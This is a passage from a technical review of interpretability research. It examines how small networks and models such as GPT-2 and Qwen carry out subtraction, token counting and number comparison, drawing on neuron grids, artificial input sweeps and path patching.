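The formula for the whole pre-activation did better than the fits to single heads, even though it has no neighbouring frequencies and far fewer coefficients. This is surprising, given the damage from dropping those frequencies. Part of the reason may be that he fitted the formula to the sum that reaches the neuron, whereas errors in separately fitted parts can add up.

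### Why the network has both lines and waves

Once attention has separated the larger number L from the smaller number S, straight lines could in principle find the answer alone. Give each candidate answer c the score

2c · (L − S) − c²

This is a function of L and c plus a function of S and c, and it is highest at c = L − S, though only slightly higher than at the neighbouring values of c. Lines therefore separate neighbouring answers poorly, but they are good at ruling out answers of the wrong size. For a difference of 40, the right answer scores 1,600, both its neighbours score 1,599, and 99 scores −1,881.

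Unlike the lines, the waves separate the right answer from nearby answers better than from some distant ones. If the three frequencies contribute equally, the right answer scores 3 and an answer that misses by 1 scores −2.2. The best-scoring wrong answers miss by at least 21 and score up to 2.2. The lines give a rough estimate of the answer's size, which is enough to rule those out.

The output weights fit this division of labour. Their frequency spectrum across candidate answers has peaks at the three key frequencies and at frequency 1. The frequency-1 component is a single broad wave that raises the scores of answers in one part of the range and lowers them in another. The output weights of neurons with a straight-line response mainly follow this broad wave, while those of each oscillating neuron follow that neuron's own frequency.

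The final logits oscillate only with a − b. Multiplying waves in a and b also creates waves in a + b, so the network has to remove those. Anders suggests that the neurons' phases make them cancel, but he ran out of time to test it. Gromov's rule for addition, adapted to subtraction, implies that each neuron's output phase should equal the phase for the larger number minus the phase for the smaller.

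### When the product formula failed

The remaining step was a formula for the activations. Following the modular-addition work, where polynomials of degree 2 had described them well, Anders approximated the effect of ReLU on the waves as

½ · [A₁ · cos(ωa + φ₁) + A₂ · cos(ωb + φ₂)] + A₃ · cos(ωa + φ₁) · cos(ωb + φ₂)

He applied ReLU to the fitted pre-activations, subtracted the linear part, fitted this expression to the remainder, and added the linear part back. Then he overwrote the network's activations with the result.

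| Replacement at the sign token | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0181 | 99.94% |
| Pre-activations: line plus waves, mirrored | 0.0222 | 99.92% |
| Activations: line, waves and fitted product | 2.496 | 19.79% |
| Activations: the same, with A₃ multiplied by 2π | 0.091 | 98.79% |

The product formula ruined the network, but multiplying its last term by 2π repaired most of the damage. Anders gives no reason for this factor and says he isn't completely satisfied with his explanation.

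Even the broken version did much better than always guessing the most common answer, 1, which is right for only 2% of pairs. Its loss of 2.496 is about what a network would get by spreading its probability evenly over 12 answers. This would make sense if the lines still gave the rough size of the answer but the waves had become too weak to pick out the right one.

Such a failure would affect the product term most. It is the only term in the formula that contains a wave in a − b. The single-number waves largely cancel across neurons, as in modular addition. If A₃ is too small, the one useful wave shrinks and everything else stays the same.

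Variance explained would change little if the formula's product coefficient were too small by a factor of 2π. In an idealised neuron with two waves of equal height and no linear part, Yip and colleagues' split of ReLU into z/2 and |z|/2 gives a product term with 0.54 times the height of each wave. The single-number waves explain 74% of the activation's variance and the product explains 22%, for a total of 96%. With the smaller coefficient, the formula still explains 81%, but the wave in a − b has only 16% of its proper strength. A linear part would add variance that the formula reproduces, which would narrow the gap between 81% and 96%.

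A₃ may not have been too small, though. A least-squares fit gives the coefficient that explains the most variance. If Anders's fit reached that optimum, enlarging A₃ made the formula describe the neurons less well, even though it raised accuracy from 20% to 99%. In the idealised neuron, the same enlargement would push the variance explained far below zero.

The linear part of the pre-activation may be the reason. The coefficient of ½ for the single-number waves is right only where the linear part is zero. ReLU passes the waves at full strength and creates no product where the linear part keeps the pre-activation well above zero, and it outputs zero where the linear part keeps the pre-activation well below zero. For waves of amplitude 1, the product coefficient is 0.54 when the linear part is 0, 0.24 when it is 1 or −1, and zero when it is 2 or −2. A formula with fixed coefficients therefore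 gets the single-number waves wrong over much of the grid. These errors may not cancel across neurons, and a larger product term could outweigh them. The cause could also be a scaling mistake in the fit. Reporting the variance explained before and after enlarging the product term would show whether the original coefficient was optimal, and refitting with the ½ as a free parameter would test the effect of the linear part.

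Under both explanations, variance explained is an unreliable measure of success. Under one, a fit can score well while missing most of what the logits use, and under the other, a fit that scores worse makes a better network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and linear, the other highly nonlinear. The network learned both reliably and read both out in the same way from its last hidden layer, but the simple feature explained more than 50% of that layer's variance and the nonlinear one about 5%.

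The product is the hard part of the subtraction network, while the straight line and the single-number waves are easy. A more useful check would measure the height of the wave in a − b in both the network's activations and the formula's, and compare the two before running the replacement test.

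## Counting letters: feeding the layer artificial mixtures

Even a simple counting task can have too many inputs for a complete sweep. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer networks to count how often each token in a sequence occurs. For the input A, B, D, D, B, B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments use an alphabet of 32 letters and sequences of ten, which gives 32¹⁰ possible inputs, or about 10¹⁵. To see what the feedforward layer does, the researchers built vectors that imitate the output of attention and fed them straight into the layer. The work appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025 as *Counting in Small Transformers*.

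The vector that normally enters the layer is what they call the mixed token. At a position that holds the letter R, it is

mixed token = e_R + sum over all positions j of a_j · e(x_j)

The term e_R is the embedding of the letter R, which the residual stream carries past the attention. In the sum, x_j is the letter at position j and a_j is the attention weight it receives. The sum includes R's own position, so R contributes to both terms.

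The feedforward layer passes the mixed token through p ReLU neurons and produces one logit for each possible count. These networks have no path around the layer, so all information about the count goes through the p neurons.

### Comparing in attention or in the neurons

Behrens and colleagues worked out by hand two sets of weights that solve the task, which they call relation-based and inventory-based counting.

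Relation-based counting compares letters in the attention. The 32 letters get embeddings of length 1 at right angles to one another, which takes at least 32 dimensions. Each sequence starts with an extra beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, whose embedding is the sum of all 32. The attention weights are plain dot products, so each position gives weight 1 to BOS, 1 to every copy of its own letter and 0 to every other letter. If the letter occurs k times, the mixed token is

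e_BOS + (k + 1) · e_R

and its dot product with e_BOS is 32 + k + 1, whichever letter R is. A single neuron with input weights e_BOS and a bias of −33 therefore has activation k.

One neuron is also enough to choose among ten answers. If the neuron's activation is k and answer c has the logit c · k − c²/2, then each logit is a straight line in k, and the logit for c = k is the highest.

This strategy can work without BOS if every letter carries the same extra component, so that attention gives weight 2 to matching letters and 1 to the rest. In the mixed token, that shared component has size 1 + 2k + (10 − k) = 11 + k.

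This version doesn't work with softmax, the usual step that makes attention weights positive and forces them to sum to 1, because the shared component then always has size 2, whatever the count. BOS avoids the problem because attention is split between it and the letters, so its weight can vary with k.

Inventory-based counting uses the neurons to compare letters. Attention is constant, with weight 2/11 on the position itself and 1/11 on each of the other nine. If the position's letter occurs k times in the sequence, the mixed token contains 1 + (k + 1)/11 of that letter and j/11 of any other letter that occurs j times. The layer has one neuron per letter, with that letter's embedding as input weights and a bias of −12/11. For the position's own letter, the pre-activation is k/11. For any other letter it is (j − 12)/11, which is always negative, so ReLU sets it to zero.

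Suppose a sequence has three Bs and five Cs. At a B, the B neuron has activation 3/11 and the C neuron is off, even though C is more common. The residual stream adds 1 for B, which lifts the B neuron above its threshold.

In the lecture *Phase transitions between mechanisms in small models of transformers*, Behrens (2025) sums up how attention and the feedforward layer divide the work. In relation-based counting, attention makes the comparisons and the feedforward layer only measures one magnitude, whereas in inventory-based counting, attention aggregates and the feedforward layer reads and thresholds each letter.

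The trained networks mostly follow the sizes these constructions predict. The researchers tried 14 values each for the embedding size and the number of neurons, with five runs per combination. Once the embedding had at least about 32 dimensions, networks with BOS and networks that used dot products without softmax came close to 100% accuracy even with very few neurons. Networks with constant attention, or with softmax and no BOS, also needed about 32 neurons. Doubling the alphabet to 64 letters moved the transition to high accuracy, but lengthening the sequences to 15 did not.

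This is good evidence that the number of letters determines the number of neurons in some designs, but weaker evidence about how any particular network counts, since training could produce weights unlike either construction. The artificial mixtures more directly test how a particular network counts.

### Varying the weight of BOS

For the first sweep, Behrens and colleagues picked a network with a BOS token, softmax, 45 embedding dimensions and two neurons, far too few to give each letter its own. It was the best of their two-neuron networks, with 99.9% accuracy.

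Its attention reverses the pattern in the construction, giving low weights to matching letters and high weights to others. Each extra copy of a letter therefore leaves more attention for BOS, whose weight rises with the count.

The researchers fed the layer the mixture

α · e_BOS + (1 − α) · e_D + e_B

This imitates a position that holds B, gives weight α to BOS and gives the rest of its attention to D. They varied α, recorded the predicted count, and marked the values of α that the network's attention produces for each count in a real sequence. The layer predicted the right count at every marked value.

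In a sequence of ten Bs, the attention not on BOS falls on B, so the true mixed token is α · e_BOS + (1 − α) · e_B + e_B. The artificial mixture has e_D in place of e_B, yet the layer still outputs ten, so it must be nearly insensitive to the difference between e_B and e_D.

That is easy for this layer because the pre-activations of its two neurons depend on at most two directions in the input. The input can therefore change along at least 43 of its 45 dimensions without affecting either pre-activation. Grant and colleagues would class such a departure from natural inputs as harmless.

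An appendix repeats the sweep with the letters B, C, D and E, and the predictions hardly depend on which letters are in the mixture. Four letters make only 12 of the 992 possible ordered pairs, so the repeats are a spot check. Covering every possible mixture would take little compute. Pre-activations are weighted sums, so the pre-activation for any blend of filler letters is the same blend of the single-letter values. It would be enough to compute the dot product of each letter's embedding with the two neurons' input weights.

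### Varying three letters

The second sweep uses a network with softmax but no BOS, 32 dimensions and 32 neurons, which reached 99.47% accuracy. The mixture is now

α_B · e_B + α_C · e_C + α_D · e_D + e_R

where the three weights sum to 1 and the residual letter R is B, C or D in turn. The prediction depends strongly on the weight of whichever letter is R, and only weakly on the other two. The researchers found the same pattern in a network with constant attention, 64 letters and 128 neurons.

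A numerical example shows how much depends on R. Take constant attention with the weights of the inventory construction, 2/11 for the position itself and 1/11 for each of the others. Training gave the 64-letter network different weights, about 0.08 and 0.11, but the argument works for those too. For a sequence with three Bs, five Cs and two Ds, the layer receives:

| Letter at the position (R) | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on D | Correct count |
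|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4/11 | 5/11 | 2/11 | 3 |
| C | 3/11 | 6/11 | 2/11 | 5 |
| D | 3/11 | 5/11 | 3/11 | 2 |

The mixtures are nearly the same in all three rows, since moving to another position only shifts 1/11 of the weight from one letter to another. The answer changes mainly because of the residual letter, which determines which letter's weight the layer uses.

For a letter that occurs k times, the weight at its own position is (k + 1)/11. Suppose the layer switches from one count to the next halfway between these values. If we fix R at B and the weight of B at 4/11, then shift weight from D to C, the prediction stays at 3 as the weight of C rises from 0 to 7/11. A researcher who ran only this sweep would conclude that the layer hardly responds to its input.

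If the researcher varies B's weight from 2/11 to 1, the prediction climbs through all ten counts, rising by one for each 1/11. If R is C, the sweep that was flat becomes a staircase, even though the mixtures of B, C and D are the same and only the letter held fixed has changed. The prediction is now 1 when C has weight 2/11 and 6 when it has weight 7/11.

Averaging over R would not help. In this idealised layer, the count before rounding is 11 times the weight of R, minus 1. Averaged over R = B, C and D, that is (11 − 3)/3, or about 2.7, for every mixture in which each letter has a weight of at least 2/11. The averaged response is flat across these mixtures, even though the layer counts perfectly for each R, because all of the variation is interaction between the residual letter and the weights.

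Requiring the weights to sum to 1 can also mislead, because a sweep along one edge of the triangle can't separate the effect of adding one letter from the effect of removing another. With R at B, moving 4/11 of the weight from B to C lowers the prediction from 5 to 1. Moving the same weight from B to D has the same effect, so the drop alone doesn't show that C suppresses the count.

The steps are even here only because attention is constant. In the 32-neuron network, attention gives matching letters more weight, and softmax then makes the steps between higher counts smaller. If each matching letter gets three times the weight of any other, k copies of the position's own letter get a total weight of 3k/(3k + 10 − k). This rises from 0.25 to 0.43 between one copy and two, but only from 0.96 to 1 between nine and ten. Behrens and colleagues attribute the uneven boundaries in their sweep to softmax.

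In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) analyse the same squeezing in a simpler model that counts spaces among other characters. They prove that a linear read-out that gives the count as a single number can never be exact after softmax. Rounding can make its output correct, but only if its weights grow with the maximum sequence length. A read-out with one logit per count, like the one Behrens and colleagues use, can keep its weights bounded, but in Shaffy and colleagues' constructions its smallest margin shrinks as sequences get longer.

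### Mixtures that real sequences produce

Most points in these sweeps never occur in a real sequence. Under constant attention, a position that holds B in a sequence of Bs, Cs and Ds can produce only 55 different mixtures, one for each way of dividing the other nine places among the three letters. The rest of the triangle lies between or beyond these mixtures. With the weights of the construction, for example, B's weight is at least 2/11 at such a position, but it is lower than that in 33% of the triangle. Predictions at points that no real sequence produces have no correct count to be compared with.

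The BOS sweep contains no real mixed tokens. Softmax gives every position some attention to itself, so a position that holds B always has some B in its attention-weighted sum, but the artificial mixture has none. The claim that the layer reads only the BOS weight therefore depends on the match at the marked values and the network's accuracy on real sequences.

Mixtures of only three letters resemble the training data because of how the researchers generated it. They filled a block of random length with one letter, repeated this with unused letters until the sequence was full, and then shuffled it. If each block's length is uniformly random, about 71% of the sequences contain three or fewer different letters, and the average is 2.9. If every letter were drawn independently, the average would be 8.7 and most of the letters present would appear only once. A three-letter mixture would then be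 far from anything in the training data.

The points between real mixtures are still useful because they show how far an input can drift before the count changes. This matters when the embedding has fewer dimensions than there are letters, because the letters' embeddings can't all be at right angles to each other, and each letter adds a little to the reading for every other letter.

Suppose the vectors for any two different letters overlap by at most ε, and attention is constant. In units of one copy, the reading for a letter that occurs once among nine others can be as high as 1 + 9ε, and the reading for a letter that occurs twice among eight others can be as low as 2 − 8ε. The first reading always stays below the second if ε is less than 1/17. Keeping ε that small for 32 letters takes at least 29 dimensions, by a known bound on how nearly perpendicular a set of vectors can be.

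Dot-product attention with one neuron per letter tolerates more overlap, because the overlap enters twice, once in the attention weight and once in the neuron's input weights. Only ε² has to be below 1/17, so the bound drops to 12 dimensions. Softmax can suppress the weight on non-matching letters further, and Behrens and colleagues give a construction with BOS and a single neuron that needs only eight dimensions. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) also finds a sharp theoretical transition that depends on how the embedding dimension compares with the vocabulary size.

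None of the networks in the counting study uses LayerNorm. In a model that applies it before the feedforward layer, a straight line of artificial mixtures would no longer be straight when it reached the neurons. Shaffy and colleagues show that normalising attention's output places the counts along a circular arc. Anyone repeating these sweeps in a larger model would have to decide whether to insert the mixtures before or after LayerNorm, and the two choices could give different staircases.

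### One set of outputs, several possible hidden layers

Both sweeps record the predicted count rather than the activations, so they describe the layer as a whole. Very different sets of neurons can produce the same predictions.

Take the inventory construction with only the letters B, C and D, and replace its three neurons with neurons for pairs of letters. The BC neuron has input weights e_B + e_C, the BD neuron has e_B + e_D and the CD neuron has e_C + e_D, all with the old bias of −12/11. At a position that holds B, the BC neuron's activation is the number of Bs and Cs divided by 11. The BD neuron's is the number of Bs and Ds divided by 11, and the CD neuron is off. Since the three letters fill all ten places, the activations add up to

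(k + 10)/11

where k is the number of Bs. By symmetry, the same sum gives the number of Cs at a C and the number of Ds at a D. The output weights can read the count from this sum, although no neuron is devoted to a single letter.

In the flat sweep, R stays at B and the sequence keeps three Bs while the number of Cs rises from 0 to 7 and the number of Ds falls from 7 to 0. In this layer, the BC neuron's activation rises from 3/11 to 10/11 and the BD neuron's falls from 10/11 to 3/11, but their sum stays at 13/11 and the predicted count stays at 3. In the original construction, the same sweep leaves the B neuron at 3/11 and the others at zero.

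Behrens and colleagues also used the singular values of the feedforward layer's first weight matrix to see how many independent directions the neurons read. In accurate networks that can only use an inventory, the values drop visibly after the 32nd, as expected if the layer reads one direction per letter. But this doesn't establish that each neuron reads one letter, because the three pair neurons also read three independent directions.

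In networks that could use either strategy, the drop is less marked, and some of those with BOS and softmax have singular values similar to those of the inventory-only networks. The researchers suggest that these may combine both strategies. Running both sweeps on the same network would help test this. A purely relation-based layer should respond only to the weight of BOS, and a purely inventory-based layer only to the weights of the letters.

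Ablation can't distinguish the strategies so easily, because both need the feedforward layer. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers with four feedforward layer designs on the same task, again using 32 letters and sequences of length ten. When they zeroed the layer's output, accuracy was near chance for all four designs.

Their results also give a reason to keep output sweeps. On the tasks they studied, gated layers kept periodic structure in combinations of neurons but made it harder to see in single neurons. A sweep of the layer's output doesn't depend on how the computation is divided among neurons, so it can describe such a layer even when the activation grids of individual neurons look messy.

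Testing a claim about single neurons requires a different measurement. For the 32-neuron network, the simplest is a table of dot products between each neuron's input weights and each letter's embedding. Under the inventory construction, each neuron would have one large entry, for a different letter than any other neuron's, whereas neurons that share letters would each have several. Recording the activations during the B, C and D sweep, separately for each R, would then show which neurons cross their thresholds when the residual letter changes.

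## Greater-than in GPT-2: a grid of input year against output year

GPT-2 Small learned to predict ordinary text, whereas the networks in the preceding cases each learned one task from examples made for it. Any arithmetic GPT-2 Small can do is therefore a by-product of learning to predict text. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied one such ability in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, using sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32, and GPT-2 usually predicts one.

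The researchers built their prompts from 120 nouns with a duration, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and 768 start years. They left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token, such as 1700, because "17" followed by "00" never occurs in the model's ordinary input. The start year's last two digits, YY, run from 02 to 98. For each YY, the researchers averaged GPT-2's output probabilities over a sample of 10,000 prompts and drew a heatmap with start years down the side and candidate output years along the top. A sharp edge runs along the diagonal. Probabilities are high for the 15 to 20 years after YY and then drop, perhaps because GPT-2 has learned how long wars and pilgrimages tend to last.

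Their main score, the probability difference, is the total probability of the years after YY minus that of the years up to YY. GPT-2 averages 81.7%. But a network that always output 99 would score 100% without using the start year, so the researchers added a second score, the probability of YY + 1 minus that of YY − 1. GPT-2 averages 6.0%. This score is small when many years share the probability. For example, if GPT-2 spread 85% of its probability evenly over the 15 years after YY, each would get only 5.7%.

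### What a single neuron can draw

In the modular-addition grids, both axes were inputs. Here only the start year is an input, and the other axis lists possible answers. A neuron has one activation per prompt, so the sweep gives it a curve of 97 values. The second axis comes from the weights. As in the 113 network's map from neurons to logits, each neuron has a fixed pattern u(c), with one value for each output year c. For start year y, the neuron's direct effect on the logit of c is

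n(y) · u(c)

where n(y) is its activation. Every row of this grid is a multiple of the same pattern, so the grid has rank one. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before the unembedding, but this only rescales each row and leaves the rank unchanged.

A perfect greater-than grid for three start years looks like this:

| Start year | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
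| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No row is a multiple of another, so no single neuron can produce this triangle. The closest one, measured by squared error, has the rows (0.54, 0.98, 1.22), (0.44, 0.78, 0.98) and (0.24, 0.44, 0.54). It prefers output 4 for every start year and varies only in how strongly. Three neurons are enough:

| Neuron | Activation for start years 1, 2, 3 | Effect on outputs 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
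| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

A different set of three neurons could add up to the same grid if each responded to just one start year and had that year's row of the triangle as its output pattern. This set would be a lookup table, whereas the neurons in the table apply thresholds to the start year. The grid of a whole layer therefore can't be used to tell which kind of neuron produced it.

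Approximating a large triangle takes fewer neurons than it has rows. Suppose ten neurons each respond to one decade of start years, raising output years in all later decades by the full amount and those in their own decade by half as much. On a 100 by 100 grid, their sum matches the perfect triangle except in the decade blocks on the diagonal, where it misses the exact cutoff. The squared error is 5% of the triangle's total sum of squares.

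The usual split into an additive part and an interaction also has to be interpreted differently when one axis lists answers. A third of the triangle's variance depends on the start year alone. This part raises or lowers the logits of all output years together, so it can't favour one year over another. Another third depends on the output year alone and always favours late years. Only the remaining third, the interaction, moves the cutoff when the start year changes.

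### The neurons of layer 10

GPT-2 has 12 layers, numbered from 0, and each feedforward layer has 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues examined layer 10 because it has a strong direct effect on the answer. They replaced each neuron's direct contribution to the logits with its value for a start year of 01 and measured the drop in performance. For most neurons the drop was almost zero.

The neurons that mattered have quite different grids. The fourth most important always raises later years. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for other start years. The tenth lowers all output years when the start year is among the last ten or so. If it lowers them equally, it cannot shift the cutoff.

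The rank-one limit prevents any of these neurons from computing greater-than alone. The sum of the top ten forms a rough triangle. Summing the top 100 or 200 makes the triangle sharper, with a consistent step between YY and YY + 1. The researchers judged these sums by eye and gave no variance figures, so it's unclear how much of the layer's triangle comes from the top ten.

The rank-one limit applies only to a neuron's direct effect on the logits. A neuron in layer 10 also feeds into layer 11, whose neurons can respond to it nonlinearly, so its indirect effect can have a different pattern across output years for each start year.

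### Choosing which components carry the real year

To trace how the start year reaches the answer, the researchers used path patching. They paired each sentence with a copy whose start year ends in 01, then ran GPT-2 on the original sentence while replacing the activations along one path with those from the copy. For example, if feedforward layer 10 normally raises the logits for years after 32, patching its direct path to the logits makes it raise those for years after 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32. In each test, the researchers chose which residual components carried the real year and which carried 01.

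They tested all 144 attention heads and all 12 feedforward layers at the last position, working backwards from the logits. The resulting circuit (the components and connections that carry out the task) contains feedforward layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads from layers 5 to 9. The heads attend to the start year and raise its logit above every other token's. The feedforward layers turn this spike into a preference for later years. Layers 9 and 10 have clearly triangular grids, while layer 11 mostly raises the logits of the first 50 years after YY.

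When only the circuit's paths carried the real year and everything else carried 01, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. In the reverse test, the circuit carried 01 and the rest of GPT-2 carried the real year, and the probability difference fell to −36.6%. It is negative because the network now acts on 01 and favors the years soon after it, which are wrong answers for most start years.

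These results show that the rest of the network hardly needs the real start year, but they don't show that GPT-2 could do the task without the rest of the network. With the 01 sentences, the other components still supply everything that doesn't depend on YY, such as the expectation that a two-digit number comes next. A component that favours late years by the same amount whatever YY is would seem unimportant in these tests, because patching wouldn't change its output.

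The route also affects how important a component looks. The researchers patched the direct path from a feedforward layer to the logits separately from its paths through later layers:

| Feedforward layer | Performance drop, direct path | Performance drop, paths through later layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Of the three layers, layer 10 matters most through the direct path and least through the indirect paths. An input-by-output grid shows only the direct path, so it would make layer 8 look minor even though layer 8 does much of the preparation for the later layers.

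Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, rechecked several of these connections without patching. Their method divides the credit for an output among the components that contributed to it in a single run. After they excluded the embedding and layer 0, which contribute heavily on almost any prompt, layer 8 was the largest contributor to layer 9 and the second largest to layer 10, but only the 27th largest to layer 11. Layer 8's indirect effect therefore probably runs mainly through layers 9 and 10.

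The rankings give more mixed support for the attention heads. Of the six heads that Hanna and colleagues identified as inputs to layer 8, the best ranked 2nd among 60 components and the worst 31st. A low rank doesn't prove that a head is unnecessary, because a head's contribution can differ from its causal effect.

### Larger years where smaller ones are needed

The circuit also works in some other sentences. GPT-2 assigns higher probability to larger numbers after "The price of that necklace ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", using nearly the same components. In a rising list of years, the original circuit kept only 67.8% of the probability difference. Adding feedforward layer 7 and two more heads raised this to 82.8%.

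But GPT-2 also predicts larger years after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be smaller. It makes the same mistake with years BC. In both cases it uses the greater-than circuit, and patching the circuit's components improves its answers. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32 and uses a different set of components.

The original sweep could not reveal this problem because it varied the start year but not the meaning of the sentence. Its heatmap is consistent both with a network that represents which event came first and with one that has learned to follow a year with a later one. The results on the reversed sentences favour the second explanation.

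Hanna and colleagues also could not show how GPT-2 represents the years it compares. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the circuit's internal states. The start years appeared in order along a curve, and the embeddings already had a similar order. But removing these directions hardly changed GPT-2's performance, so the model doesn't depend on them alone.

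### Replacing neurons with learned features

Because the triangle is spread over many neurons, later researchers looked for other units that might describe it more simply. A transcoder is a substitute for a feedforward layer, trained to imitate it using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied one to layer 10. The features that varied most across the year prompts received information about two-digit numbers through head 1 of layer 9, one of the seven heads in the circuit.

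In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire used a version with 589,824 features, which can write to several layers at once. The researchers selected the most influential features on a single prompt, with the start year 1711, and then drew their input-by-output grids using about 100 start years. Each feature's direct effect is still its activation multiplied by a fixed pattern, so these grids also have rank one.

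Some features behave almost the same for every start year. One of the most influential always strongly raises output years above 60, so it can't determine where the cutoff falls. Other features are active for very few start years. One raises output years between about 10 and 30 but only for start years 6 to 14, and another is active only for start year 11. Goodfire notes that these narrow features look more like special-case lookups than Hanna and colleagues' neurons do.

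This is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses a lookup table, because Goodfire selected the features on a prompt with start year 11. That favours features specific to 11 and excludes any that respond only to, say, 70. Goodfire acknowledges this limitation. Repeating the selection for every start year and counting the features that recur would show how much of the task the narrow features handle.

Other features follow number patterns that aren't comparisons. One raises even outputs when the start year is odd. Those include the years just before and after the start year, so it doesn't help separate them. Another is active mainly for start years ending in 1 and raises outputs ending in 2. It could help sharpen the cutoff, since it raises YY + 1 but not YY − 1.

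### The same task in other models

Later studies suggest that models can do this task equally well in different ways. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. All three ranked a valid year first on 99.6% of prompts. In each model, Xu took the five heads that attended most selectively from the last position to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 1 in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE.

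Ablating the heads affected OLMo even though its accuracy dropped only slightly. The average gap between its logits for valid and invalid years shrank from 5.0 to 3.0. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, because start years only went up to 88 and a model that always answered 99 would be right every time. Measuring how the cutoff moves with the start year would show whether OLMo still used the start year after the ablation.

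Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. DistilGPT-2 was 87.3% accurate, against 94.0% for GPT-2. Head 1 in its layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945. They interpret this as a comparison mechanism moving to an earlier layer. But DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, so it may have inherited the head. Similar attention patterns show only that the two heads attend to the same tokens, and Hanna and colleagues attribute the comparison itself to the feedforward layers.

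### From a list of years to yes or no

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied several newer models with a different question, "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. Because the answer is "Yes" or "No", only the difference between those two logits matters, and the output axis shrinks to a single number. This removes the rank-one obstacle, so one neuron that responds to both operands could in principle determine the answer.

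Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 99.8% of 1,000 such prompts correctly. The researchers paired each prompt with a copy in which the two numbers were swapped, which changed the correct answer from "Yes" to "No". They copied individual heads' outputs from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt. Head 5 in layer 24 restored 0.37 of the logit difference between the two prompts, head 7 in the same layer restored 0.20, and no other head restored more than 0.08. Swapping is a more selective test than replacing a year with 01 because it changes only the order of the numbers.

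Both heads receive information from head 12 in layer 20. Head 5 then contributes most to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and head 7 to a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No". The researchers found these neurons by their effect on the two logits and didn't measure their activations across a sweep of number pairs. The neurons may compare the numbers or just pass on a comparison made earlier.

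Bhardia and colleagues argue that the two heads create the comparison, because the first two principal components separate "Yes" from "No" prompts after layer 24 but not before it. This evidence is weak because the answer could already be present before layer 24 in a direction with little variance, which a plot of two components would not show.

They found a similar structure in three other Qwen models but not in Llama3-8B or Gemma2-9B, where the two kinds of prompt separated well before the layer with the most influential head. They also argue that no small group of heads stands out in those two models. Their scores support this for Gemma, whose top two heads scored 0.08 and 0.07, but not for Llama. Llama's top head scored 0.23 and the next 0.09, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two scored 0.22 and 0.13.

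### Grids with both numbers as inputs

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, examined whether a model's internal arrangement of numbers plays a causal role in comparison, a question Hanna and colleagues had left open. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers, using 1,000 pairs in both orders. As in GPT-2, the numbers lay along a curve, but they also found a single straight direction for each number that did affect the answer. When they replaced a state's position along that direction with the position from another prompt, the model often changed its choice.

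The copied information determined whether the model output the first or second number, not the value of that number. After the researchers copied states from the pair (60, 10) into the pair (3, 10), the model output 3. The copied states carried the result that the first number was larger, so the model output the first number in the new prompt.

An attention head in layer 14 brings the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream adds the two directions. Hindupur and colleagues varied both numbers across a grid and recorded the neurons' responses. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within a limited range, while others mark a region of the grid. Some neurons in layer 15 combine these local results and respond positively almost everywhere the second number is larger, and negatively elsewhere. The researchers identified six comparison neurons in each layer.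 Holding these 12 neurons at their original values greatly reduced the effect of changing the two number directions.

In these grids, single Qwen neurons come close to producing the triangle that no single GPT-2 neuron could produce. The grids have different axes, so this doesn't show that Qwen's neurons are more capable. Both axes here are input numbers, so a neuron's activation can change freely from cell to cell. GPT-2's grid has the output year on one axis, and the output weights fix the pattern along every row.

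## Addition in large language models: simple rules or waves

Large language models can add small numbers in a single step. Researchers can vary a and b in a prompt such as "a + b =", much as they sweep the inputs of a toy network. But these models learned from ordinary text, so a neuron that responds to certain sums may do something different in a news story or a table. The sweep also covers only one prompt format, and the format can affect how well a model adds. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with six to seven billion parameters, add noticeably better when the instruction "Output ONLY a number." comes before the sum.

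Two research groups ran sweeps on some of the same models but described the neurons very differently. One found a collection of simple rules, such as "the answer lies between 150 and 180", while the other found waves like those in the networks that learned modular addition.

### Sorting grids into rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used the four basic operations with operands from 0 to 300 and kept only problems with a single-token answer, so the grids for some operations are incomplete. The subtraction grid, for example, covers only the triangle where the answer isn't negative.

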